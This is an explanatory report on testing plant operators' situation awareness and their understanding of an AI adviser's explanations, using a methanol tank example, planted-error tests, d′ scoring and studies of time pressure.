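These figures favour SAGAT, but Endsley invented it and counted results generously. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that a study counted as a success if at least one of its results was significant, however many were not. They also object to treating a non-significant effect of the freezes as no effect, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. The ranking of the two methods may well still hold, because Endsley counted both in the same way, but the 94% figure is less certain.

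### How weakly awareness predicts performance

If awareness matters, operators with higher awareness scores should perform better. Endsley reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that one score can be calculated exactly from the other.

But Endsley averaged only results that were significant or nearly so, and Bakdash and colleagues calculated how much this inflated the correlations. The typical study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to pass even the looser of Endsley's two significance tests, so weaker results were left out of the average. The typical paper also reported three correlations for each measure. If the true correlation were 0.29, a single test would be significant 41% of the time, and at least one of three would be significant 79% of the time.

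They then took 38 of the papers in Endsley's analysis and included all 241 reported results. The average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and about 92% of the individual results were below Endsley's average. Even 0.29 may be too high, since in 14 of the papers they counted 139 further associations that the original researchers had tested but not reported in full, usually because the associations weren't significant.

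A larger meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues (2021) covered 678 results from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26. The plausible range for an individual result ran from −0.15, where operators with higher awareness scores perform slightly worse, to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderately positive. The two findings may be close, since many psychologists would call a correlation near 0.3 moderate.

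If both scores follow normal distributions, a correlation of 0.26 means an operator with above-average awareness has a 58% chance of above-average performance. With Endsley's correlation of 0.46, the chance would be 65%.

### What a weak correlation means

Bakdash and colleagues conclude that measures of awareness capture relatively little of what determines performance. They warn that a display or course that improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and suggest that the main theories may need revision.

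Endsley argues in defence that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. This is plausible for the tank. Consider 100 simulator runs with an AI adviser, half of them by operators who understand the fault. In 90 runs the advice is right and everyone saves the tank by following it. In the other 10 the advice is wrong. The five operators who understand the fault reject the advice and save the tank, and the five who don't understand the fault fail. Awareness decides the outcome in every run where the advice is wrong, yet its correlation with success across all 100 runs is only 0.23.

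Performance depends on more than awareness. In an experiment by Ulrich with a simplified nuclear plant, students and professional operators performed similarly even though the operators had better awareness. The operators did noticeably worse on the first trial, probably because habits from their real control room did not fit the simplified one.

Unreliable measurement also lowers the observed correlation. For illustration, if two tests had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 would mean no random error, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.40 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.26. The theory may therefore still be right, but that doesn't help a plant much, because the plant has only the unreliable score to use.

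The defence can explain away any result. Bakdash and colleagues object that Endsley let statistical significance determine which results were relevant, so the evidence could hardly have gone against the hypothesis. Their objection stands even if Endsley is right that some kinds of awareness matter more than others. To test that idea, researchers must say in advance which answer should predict which action. For the tank, they could predict that operators who know the nitrogen source is dead will start the backup supply instead of opening the valve and waiting. If knowing this made no difference to what operators did, the plant would have little reason to keep the question.

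A plant can therefore use awareness scores to find gaps in what its operators know, but a good average score does not mean they will handle the emergency well, so the plant has to measure that separately.

### What eye tracking adds

An eye tracker records where the operator looks and for how long, without the operator having to answer questions. It can help explain a wrong answer. If an operator gets the nitrogen supply pressure wrong and never looked at it, the plant might move the reading or make it more prominent. If the operator looked at it for two seconds and still got it wrong, the reading may be hard to interpret. The recording also shows whether the operator checked the supply before or after opening the valve.

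Eye tracking measures perception at best, and gives little evidence of comprehension or projection. People can look straight at a number without taking it in, and an operator who looks at the supply pressure for a long time may be thinking hard or confused.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed studies that compared physiological signals with direct measures. Ten of the studies used SAGAT or a variant, and four of these found a significant correlation between its scores and at least one eye-tracking measure. Since a tracker produces many measures, such as the number of fixations and the time spent on each area, one of them will sometimes correlate by chance. This evidence is too weak to justify replacing probe questions with eye tracking, and using eye tracking to detect lost awareness during live operation is harder still.

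Participants in the formaldehyde experiment did not report that the glasses disturbed them. But Amazu and colleagues found that the equipment needed careful calibration, and they say that people accept it only in tests and simulators.

### How much awareness is enough

Researchers mostly use awareness scores to compare displays, which doesn't require a pass mark, but a plant needs one to decide whether its operators know enough. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that systems under test are commonly required to maintain or improve awareness, but that there is no single standard method or metric for measuring it. The plant has to set and defend its own mark, and there are at least three ways to do it.

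**The pass mark can require every safety-critical answer to be right.** The analyst selects the few questions where a wrong answer could lead to a dangerous action. For the tank, these would cover the cause of the falling pressure, the state of the nitrogen supply and the time left. An operator who gets any of them wrong fails, however well they answer the rest. This ties the pass mark to the hazard, but it relies on the analyst to choose the right questions. It is also sensitive to chance. An operator with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly will get five out of five only 77% of the time. An operator who guesses between a failed controller and a failed source will be right half the time, so the plant has to repeat the question in runs with different faults. Freezing the simulator too early, such as one minute after the alarm, would also fail operators who were on course to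 finish the diagnosis in the three minutes allowed.

**The plant could find a score that separates good outcomes from bad ones.** It would run many trials, compare the operators' scores with what happened to the tank, and set the mark where failures become rare. This bases the mark on data, but the correlation between scores and outcomes is low. Suppose it is 0.26, both measures follow normal distributions and the worst 10% of runs count as bad. If the plant sets the mark at the average score, half its operators will fail. About 6% of runs by those who pass will be bad, compared with 14% for those who fail. That difference is real, but it is a poor basis for telling one operator that they are safe and another that they are not. A mark chosen to fit one set of trials also tends to work less well on the next, so the plant would have to confirm it with new operators and scenarios.

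**A plant can test whether operators are less aware with the adviser than in the existing control room.** The same operators deal with comparable faults with and without the adviser, and the plant checks that their awareness has not fallen by more than a margin it set beforehand. The plant then doesn't have to define how much awareness is enough in absolute terms. But the test assumes that the existing control room is good enough, and a plant with screens like those at Milford Haven could pass while remaining dangerous. The test also can't compare answers to questions about the adviser, such as what its valve setting assumes, because the existing control room has no adviser.

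A small trial can also make "no loss" look better supported than it is. Suppose 24 operators average 80% without the adviser and 78% with it, and the standard deviation of the change across operators is 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 4. The drop is not statistically significant, but the interval includes losses greater than 5 points, so a plant that had set 5 points as its maximum tolerable loss would not have shown that it met that limit.

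For the tank, the first requirement should be that operators answer the critical questions correctly, because one wrong belief about the nitrogen supply can make the whole response fail. Comparing answers to the remaining questions with those from the existing control room can show whether the adviser has drawn operators' attention away from the rest of the plant. Simulator outcomes are better for checking the choice of critical questions than for setting a cut-off. If operators who get the supply question wrong save the tank as often as those who get it right, even in runs where the source has failed, the analyst has probably misunderstood how operators save it.

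What the plant should do next also depends on how many operators make the same mistake. If one operator in 20 repeatedly misjudges the supply pressure, that operator needs more training, but if ten do, the plant should redesign the screen and test it again.

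## Testing whether an explanation has been understood

An operator can know the state of the tank and still misunderstand the advice about it, like the one who opened the valve as advised and also slowed the pump. If asked beforehand, that operator might well have said the explanation was clear.

Asking the operator "Was this clear?" cannot reveal this misunderstanding. The operator would say yes, because short, familiar sentences feel clear and they had nothing to check their reading against. An operator who had understood the screen would give the same answer, so the test needs questions with right and wrong answers.

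### How far people overrate their understanding

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, compared how well people thought they understood an AI with how well they could predict its output. Participants played private lenders who saw loan requests with the AI's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Colours showed the SHAP weight of each fact about the borrower. After exploring these explanations, participants wrote down how they thought the AI worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and finally saw their scores. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

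A moderator guided 40 participants by video, and their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.73 over the session. Another 107 people worked alone online, and theirs fell from 4.75 to 3.64, which was lower than the 4.33 they had given before seeing any explanation. The moderated group got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the group working alone got 2.66, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing.

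The online group's ratings of their own understanding hardly changed while they wrote their accounts and answered the questions, and dropped only when they saw their scores. A plant should therefore show operators their test results, because taking a test may not be enough for them to notice a misunderstanding. The participants were laypeople, and those online spent less than four minutes on average exploring the explanations, so trained operators may overrate themselves less.

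### When ratings and prediction questions mislead

Asking people to predict the AI's output is better than asking for a rating, but it can also mislead. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals. A simulated AI, which was wrong a quarter of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

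In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, using explanations that showed either similar meals or ingredient lists. They were right 64% of the time with either kind, and 62% preferred the similar meals. In another experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations. This time 63% preferred the ingredient lists, but when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, compared with 63% with the similar meals.

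A designer who followed the preferences of people making real decisions would have chosen the explanation with which people missed more errors, and the prediction task would not have revealed the problem. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it when making a decision. Judging photographs of food is very different from running a plant, but the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Operators therefore need to be tested with both prediction questions, which show what they can work out when they try, and planted errors, which show whether they do so while running the process.

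### What newer studies add

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), which reports an experiment with 200 people, found that explanations changed how predictable an AI system felt but not how often people predicted it correctly. When the researchers made the system more random, people predicted it less accurately but did not find it less predictable. People who trusted the system more tended to predict it less accurately. However, those who rated it as more predictable on a carefully tested six-question scale tended to predict it better. A plant could use such a scale to decide which operators to question further, but not to pass anyone.

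Language models may widen the gap between how well operators say they understand an explanation and how well they do. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text from a language model to charts that explain an AI's output raised 128 participants' ratings of their understanding and trust. Plant managers who collected only those ratings could not tell whether operators had learned something or had just found the text easy to read.

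People also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants generally understood what the explanations showed, but when they wanted to know something else, they often made up an answer without realising it. Extra explanations, on a dashboard or from a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. In an online study with 316 people, a chatbot that also pointed out what people could not learn from the explanation worked better. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) had already found that people read the explanations they considered easiest correctly, but also read too much into them.

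The tank's first screen could easily lead an operator to make this mistake. The instruction on it is to start the backup supply if the pressure keeps falling, and an operator may conclude that the adviser has checked that the backup is ready. The test should therefore include a few questions whose correct answer is "the screen doesn't show this".

### Hoffman and colleagues' measures

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) collects methods for testing whether an explanation works. The published version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), lists six kinds of measure.

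| What it measures | How |
|---|---|
| Goodness of the explanation | Independent judges, not the designers, answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has enough detail |
| Satisfaction | Users rate statements about the explanation from 1 to 5 after working with the system |
| Mental model | Users predict the AI's output, restate how it works or find faults in an explanation |
| Curiosity | Users tick their reasons for asking for an explanation |
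| Trust | Users rate, several times during the trial, whether they trust the output and would follow it |
| Performance | Researchers measure how well the user and the AI do the job together |

Only the mental-model methods test understanding directly. Designers can still use the satisfaction scale to learn that a screen needs rewriting, but a high score means only that operators feel they understand. Good performance does not prove understanding either. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They recommend using more than one method, because someone who does well on one may do badly on another. They also recommend asking people for their confidence and reasons with each prediction.

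### A test for the tank

The plant can do the first four of the test's five steps with the simulator paused, but the last needs live runs. The questions asked during the pauses use the same illustrative figures as before. In them, the controller has failed, the nitrogen source is healthy, the pump is at full speed and the adviser recommends 40%.

| Step | Item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict the advice in a new state | You halve the pump speed. What will the adviser recommend now? | 20% |
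| 2. Say what would alter the advice | What change in the nitrogen supply would make the adviser stop recommending the valve, and what would it recommend instead? | A collapse in supply pressure. Start the backup and slow the pump |
| 3. Predict the effect of each action | What will the tank pressure do if you open the valve to 40%? If you also halve the pump speed? If you leave the valve shut and stop the pump? | Hold steady. Rise 3 mbar a minute. Hold steady |
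| 4. Restate the reason | A colleague has just walked in. Explain why the adviser wants 40% and what has to be true for that to work | See below |
| 5. Catch a planted error | The pump is running at half speed. The adviser recommends 40% and explains that this will replace the liquid leaving the tank | Reject it, because 40% lets in twice the nitrogen needed |

The question about what would change the advice is worth asking even of operators who predict well. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, mentions one in which asking people to manipulate the AI's output revealed differences that did not appear when they only predicted it. Counterfactual explanations, which state what would change the advice, may also be harder to understand. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions,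 found that people understood them less well than explanations that showed the influence of each input. The tank's screen relies on a counterfactual, so the plant should check that operators can use it.

To score the restatement, the analyst can adapt a method from Hoffman and colleagues, who break an expert's explanation into separate statements and count how many of them the user also makes. An expert's account of the 40% might contain four:

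- The automatic controller has failed.
- The nitrogen source is still working.
- At 40%, nitrogen comes in as fast as methanol goes out.
- The setting is right only for the present pump speed.

An operator who says "the controller's gone, so I set the valve by hand to get the nitrogen back" has made one of the four statements. Counting statements is not enough, because an operator could make three and leave out the working source, which matters most if the source has failed. The plant should mark the statements about the source and the pump speed as essential.

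Planted errors need the most preparation. Each should be an error that the adviser could really make, such as a setting based on a frozen pump-speed reading, and the operator must be able to detect it from the instruments. The explanation on the screen has to match the wrong advice, as it would in a real failure. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) report that a language model refused all five times they instructed it to state a falsehood about the test materials. It sometimes explained why, which revealed that the error was planted. They now insert errors with ordinary code after the model has replied. The tank's engineers could do the same by changing the adviser's setting in the simulator before it reaches the screen.

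The planted errors should come on a different day from the questions, and operators should not have to talk through their reasoning during the runs. They can give their reasons as soon as each run ends. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals, the participants' preferences resembled those from the prediction experiment rather than those from the decision-making one. The researchers suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations.

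### Scoring the planted errors

Suppose each operator receives 40 recommendations, of which 30 are correct and 10 are wrong. At six minutes a run this takes four hours, so the plant would spread it over several sessions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. The analyst can use the hit and false-alarm rates to calculate d′, which here measures how well the operator tells correct advice from wrong.

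| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Agreement with the adviser | 36 of 40 (90%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Right decisions | 32 of 40 (80%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| d′ | 1.83 − 0.52 ≈ 1.3 | 1.28 − (−0.84) ≈ 2.1 |

A manager who looked only at agreement would prefer A, although A accepted most of the wrong advice. An operator who accepted everything would score even higher, at 100%. Agreement counts accepting good advice and accepting bad advice alike, and because most advice is good, the total barely reflects how operators handle bad advice. The plant's own records have the same problem, since they may show how often operators followed the adviser but not which recommendations were wrong.

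The plant should also calculate each operator's general readiness to accept advice, usually written c. It is minus half the sum of the two numbers whose difference is d′, and a negative value means the operator leans towards accepting. A scores −1.2 and B −0.2. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a 290-person experiment that compared four forms of AI assistance with no assistance, used both measures to look for differences in strategy that performance alone can hide.

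If one recommendation in 50 is wrong in real service, and both operators behave as they did in the test, B will make more than twice as many mistakes as A. Out of 1,000 recommendations, A would reject 33 correct ones and accept 14 wrong ones, while B would reject 98 correct ones and accept 4 wrong ones. The plant should still prefer B if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 6.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. For the tank it almost certainly does, because an operator who wrongly rejects the advice can stop the pump and lose some production, while one who wrongly accepts it may let air in.

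The test also has to include plenty of correct advice because, as Peh and colleagues point out, scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. An operator who rejected all 40 recommendations would catch every planted error. Peh and colleagues suggest placing surprising but true statements beside the errors. For the tank, one could be a correct recommendation to open the valve much less than usual because the pump is running slowly.

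If an operator accepts all 30 correct recommendations, the analyst has to adjust the counts before calculating d′. The standard correction, which Peh and colleagues use, adds one half to each count and one to each total. The analyst must apply it to every operator, which lowers A's score to 1.2 and B's to 2.0. With so few wrong recommendations, the correction also gives an operator who accepts all 40 a d′ of 0.45 when it should be zero. The raw counts should therefore always appear beside the score.

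Even with 40 recommendations, chance can affect the result considerably. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between A and B runs from about −0.8 to 2.4, so the test has not firmly shown that B is better at telling good advice from bad. A small number of planted errors provides even weaker evidence. An operator who catches five out of five could, at 95% confidence, still be missing up to 45% of such errors. To show at the same confidence that the operator misses fewer than 10%, the plant would need to plant 29 errors and the operator would have to catch them all.

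The plant has to choose its own pass mark, as it does for awareness scores. Hoffman and colleagues say of such thresholds that "Metrics come from policy". The rule for critical awareness questions can apply here too, so that an operator who opens the valve onto a dead nitrogen source and waits fails regardless of their d′.

### Right answers for other reasons

An operator with 20 years at the plant may reject the 40% at half pump speed without having read the explanation. That is good for the tank, but it isn't evidence that the explanation works. Plant managers need to know whether the operator relied on the explanation or on experience, because a newer operator won't have the same experience.

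The plant can test whether an explanation helps operators catch errors by randomly assigning operators to two groups, one that sees the AI's advice with the explanation and one that sees the advice alone. Both groups have the same instruments and the same 10 planted errors. Suppose each group has 12 operators. Those with the explanation catch 8 errors on average, those without it catch 6, and the standard deviation in each group is 2. The explanation then accounts for about two of the eight catches, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.7. Many plants can't spare 24 operators, so they may have to pool results with similar sites.

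Buçinca and colleagues used this comparison and added a group with no AI. People were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations, so most of the improvement came from the recommendations. Berger and colleagues reanalysed four sets of experiments in which the AI explained its advice. They found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong, so a plant should not assume that its own explanations will help operators do this.

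Prior knowledge can also change how people read the explanation itself. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested 96 people on an AI that recognised handwritten digits, some in a familiar script and some in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. People's response times and their views of whether the AI was correct differed greatly between the two scripts. Each of the plant's groups therefore needs a similar mix of new and experienced operators, and engineers or students cannot stand in for either.

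Some questions separate knowledge of the adviser from knowledge of the plant more directly. The adviser switches from recommending the valve to recommending the backup supply when the probability that the controller is at fault falls below two-thirds. A question could set that probability at 70%, with the supply pressure slightly low, and ask what the adviser will recommend. The correct answer is the valve. A cautious, experienced operator might start the backup in that situation, and one who predicts that the adviser will recommend it has given their own judgement instead of the adviser's.

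In some runs, operators can also write down their plan before the advice appears. If the plan already matches the advice, accepting it shows little about whether they understood the explanation. Berger and colleagues calculate their scores from the cases where the person and the AI disagree. Across ten datasets, people took up correct advice that contradicted their own judgement in only 34% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 80%. Writing down a plan probably makes operators more independent of the AI, so the plant should score these runs separately.

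### Trust and leaked questions

Those figures are some reason to worry that planted errors will damage trust. If people already ignore much of the good advice that contradicts them, a test that teaches them to expect bad advice could make the adviser useless. Hoffman and colleagues note that trust in a machine can be hard to restore once lost. The loss of trust also seems to depend on the kind of error. In Buçinca and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, people who thought a mistake was reasonable for an AI to make lost less trust than people who found it inconsistent with the AI's other mistakes.

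The plant can limit the damage by inserting errors only in the simulator and by telling operators beforehand that some of the advice will be wrong. After the test, an instructor should go through every inserted error and say how often the real adviser is wrong, since a quarter of the advice in the test is wrong, far more than operators should expect from the real adviser. Operators who have been warned will look harder for errors, so they probably catch a larger share of them in the test than they would on an ordinary shift.

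Operators also talk to one another, and once a crew has heard that the trick is the pump speed, the item tests memory. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, discuss a standard remedy from educational testing, which is to write many versions that share what makes the item difficult and differ in everything else. For the tank, three pump speeds, three liquid levels and four faults could be combined into 36 versions. Some will be harder than others, so the plant should try them out before it compares operators' scores. It should also keep some versions out of training, because an operator who catches the familiar errors but misses the new ones has not learned how to check the advice.

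## How time pressure changes the use of advice and explanations

Most of the experiments on explanations described so far let people take as long as they wanted. An operator dealing with falling tank pressure has a deadline, which may change how much of the advice they check. Researchers have studied this mainly with short laboratory tasks, and their results do not all agree.

### The alien clinic

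In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to solve logic puzzles in which they played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, participants saw a list of symptoms and a set of rules, and had to work out which medicine the rules allowed. Some rules led to an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, which another rule used. The best medicine scored 1, a valid but second-best one scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0.

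The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have scored 70% on its own. It explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it. Some participants saw the advice along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of advice with the puzzle, advice after answering, and no advice. A smaller fourth group never got advice.

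The researchers created time pressure by putting two clocks on the screen. One counted down the shift, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero. Participants did not lose a puzzle if they exceeded the recommended time.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the clocks. The researchers expected time pressure to increase overreliance, which is giving the AI's answer when it is wrong or second-best. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance rose only from 51% to 56%, which could easily be chance. But people who had worked with the clocks kept hurrying after they were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 new people either clocks or no clocks for a single 20-minute shift.

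| Help in the second experiment | Score, no clocks → clocks | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Time pressure had the expected effect this time. When the advice came first, people under pressure worked almost twice as fast and followed far more of the bad advice. Their scores hardly fell, because most of the advice was good and a mistake lost them one alien, so following the AI quickly was a decent strategy. People who answered before seeing the advice relied on the AI less and scored about the same, but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

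Unlike control-room work, the task was not safety-critical, all the information was on the screen, and prior knowledge did not help. Participants could also easily verify an explanation by looking up the rule and checking whether it held. The overreliance figures include second-best medicines, which a participant could check, find valid and reasonably accept, so 59% is not the share of wrong prescriptions that participants accepted.

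### People who rely heavily on the advice

Some participants consistently followed the AI much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how much they overrelied on the AI, and could predict from the first ten minutes which half a person would fall into during the last ten. Only the half that relied less scored better than both the AI alone and people without help.

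On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised scores from 55% to 70% among the half who relied more on it. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of the people who got mixed help, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tried to use this difference in overreliance to personalise assistance. They used two planted errors, which the paper calls probe questions, to sort 147 people into higher and lower overreliance halves with 92% accuracy. Adding personality questionnaires did not improve the accuracy. This sorting is a much coarser judgement than a pass mark, because it shows who relies on the AI more than the average person in the group, not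 whether anyone is safe.

In a second experiment, with 526 people, the program adapted its help to each person after two planted errors. People who relied more on the AI saw its advice only when it was certain. They scored 3 percentage points above the AI, compared with 3 points below it when they always saw the advice first. Across all participants, though, adapting the help brought no significant gain. The method also assumed that the AI was uncertain exactly when it was wrong. If a plant's AI could identify its own errors that reliably, the plant could withhold the bad advice from everyone.

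In the first of these experiments, everyone spent ten minutes with a random mix of help, and participants who relied less on the advice learned to check it. Afterwards they followed only 22% of wrong recommendations, whichever kind of help they received. In the second experiment, the help changed after about six minutes, and the lighter users who received the personalised version followed 41% of wrong recommendations. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that this group had too little time to learn to check. If so, an operator's first hours with an adviser deserve care, because the habits formed then may persist.

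### Studies with weaker or opposite effects

In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They judged the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Showing them more of the automation's reasoning improved their accuracy but did not cancel the harm from the shorter deadline.

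Experts can also show automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume all is well when there is none, without checking. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

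Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people with less time relied more on a system's advice but did not clearly accept more of its errors. The 129 participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, said whether they showed the same person, and then saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their own answer on 17.7% of trials after viewing the faces for 2 seconds and 14.8% after 10 seconds. When the system was wrong, its advice cut their accuracy by 44% after 2 seconds and 31% after 10 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The faces had also disappeared by the time the advice came, so participants could not look at them again to check it.

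Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 military cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether a drone should attack. They report no effect of the deadline or the AI on how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible with the AI and with less time. The study measured attacks, not how often participants accepted wrong advice, so it provides little evidence about whether they checked the AI's advice.

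Cao and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues discuss in their first paper, found the opposite. Their participants answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation, and having less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less.

### Why people check less

Under a deadline, people tend to keep whatever answer they already have, which would explain much of this disagreement. If the AI's advice comes first, they keep the AI's answer, so time pressure increases reliance. If they have already worked out their own answer, keeping it is quickest. The face-matching study suggests that this also depends on how confident they are in that answer. Participants who had only guessed switched to the system's correct verdict 30% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had felt certain, and the guessers were just as ready to switch when the verdict was wrong.

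People also take into account what they give up to check advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify advice with a calculator but lost money each time they did. They verified more when the stakes were high. When the aid showed more of its reasoning, they verified less, and their decisions were no more accurate. An explanation can therefore replace a check that the designer hoped it would encourage.

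In the illustrative time budget for the tank, an operator who doesn't read or check the advice has a 1.3% chance of running out of time. Taking the full 60 seconds to read and check it raises that chance to 3.7%. Suppose that one recommendation in 50 is wrong and the full check catches 80% of those errors. The check then prevents a wrong action in 1.6% of emergencies but adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of running out of time. If both failures are equally bad, it is sensible for the operator to skip the check.

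A shorter check can be worth making. If a 15-second look at the nitrogen supply pressure catches half of the errors, it prevents a wrong action in 1% of emergencies and adds only 0.4 percentage points to the chance of running out of time. Halving the pump speed a minute after the alarm also gives the operator more time, and brings the chance of running out well below 1% even with the full check. If the operator reliably stops the pump at the deadline, running out of time leads to lost production instead of letting air in, so the full check is worth making again.

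The design of the explanation also affects how long people take to decide. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had already given an answer made a second decision. Compared with having no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long over it when the explanation highlighted the important features, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

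Longer and more persuasive explanations may not be worth the extra time they take. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, but mainly when it was wrong. The most persuasive version also made people much slower.

### Choosing what to show, and when

**Teaching the adviser's reasoning before the shift** leaves operators less to work out in an emergency. An operator who already knows that the valve setting depends on pump speed needs only the present setting and the supply pressure. The habit results suggest that training should include wrong advice from the start, so that checking becomes routine. But the plant has to repeat the training, because knowledge fades without use and goes out of date when the software changes. Swaroop and colleagues' participants learned over minutes,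 so their results don't show how long an operator's habits last.

A display can show one line of explanation first and give more detail on request. This keeps the screen quick to read, but the operator has to know when to ask for more. In an experiment reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people who could choose how much of the automation's reasoning to see chose to see more on 41% of missions. They did so when a mission seemed difficult, and the stakes did not affect their choice. They were no better at judging the advice than people with a fixed display.

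Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a similar weakness without time pressure. Participants could open the AI's similarity score for two faces, but did so in 12% of cases when the AI was right and only 20% when it was wrong. A failed nitrogen source looks like an ordinary controller fault, so an operator may see no reason to ask for more information. The supply pressure must therefore stay on the first screen.

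**The screen should show the predicted outcomes of two or three actions side by side.** In the alien clinic, people who relied less on the AI often confirmed that a second-best medicine was valid and didn't look for a better one. A tank operator could likewise confirm that opening the valve should work without noticing that stopping the pump works whichever fault is present. A short version of the earlier table of predicted pressures, with one row each for setting the valve, slowing the pump and stopping it, would show this on the screen.

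The comparison saves the operator some mental arithmetic, which may be why extra information does not always slow people down. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their own experiments and found that fuller displays made decisions both faster and more accurate. But an awkward layout can cancel out that saving. In a medical diagnosis task described in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, people using a less reliable AI needed 91 seconds with a table, 107 with a decision tree and 113 with a flowchart. With a more reliable AI, the decision tree was the quickest format, at 79 seconds. A plant that measures reading times only with correct advice could therefore allow operators too little time.

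Operators should be asked for their own view before they see the AI system's advice, but only when there is time. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each X-ray of luggage. An automated aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. That result favours asking first, even under pressure, but a luggage screener makes one yes-or-no judgement about an image. A tank operator first has to gather several readings, and a guess made before then gives little protection.

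Kokje and colleagues tested a version that saves time by showing advice only when the AI disagrees with the person's first answer. People accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% when advice appeared immediately. However, in another 1.9% of cases the person and the AI made the same mistake, so no advice appeared and nothing prompted the person to check again. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The tank's screen should therefore show the supply pressure and the predicted result even when the operator and the AI agree.

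The design closest to the alien study's results would ask only the operators who rely more on the AI to answer before seeing its advice. But a screen that works differently for each operator would complicate teamwork and handovers. It would be simpler to use planted errors to decide who needs more practice at checking the advice.

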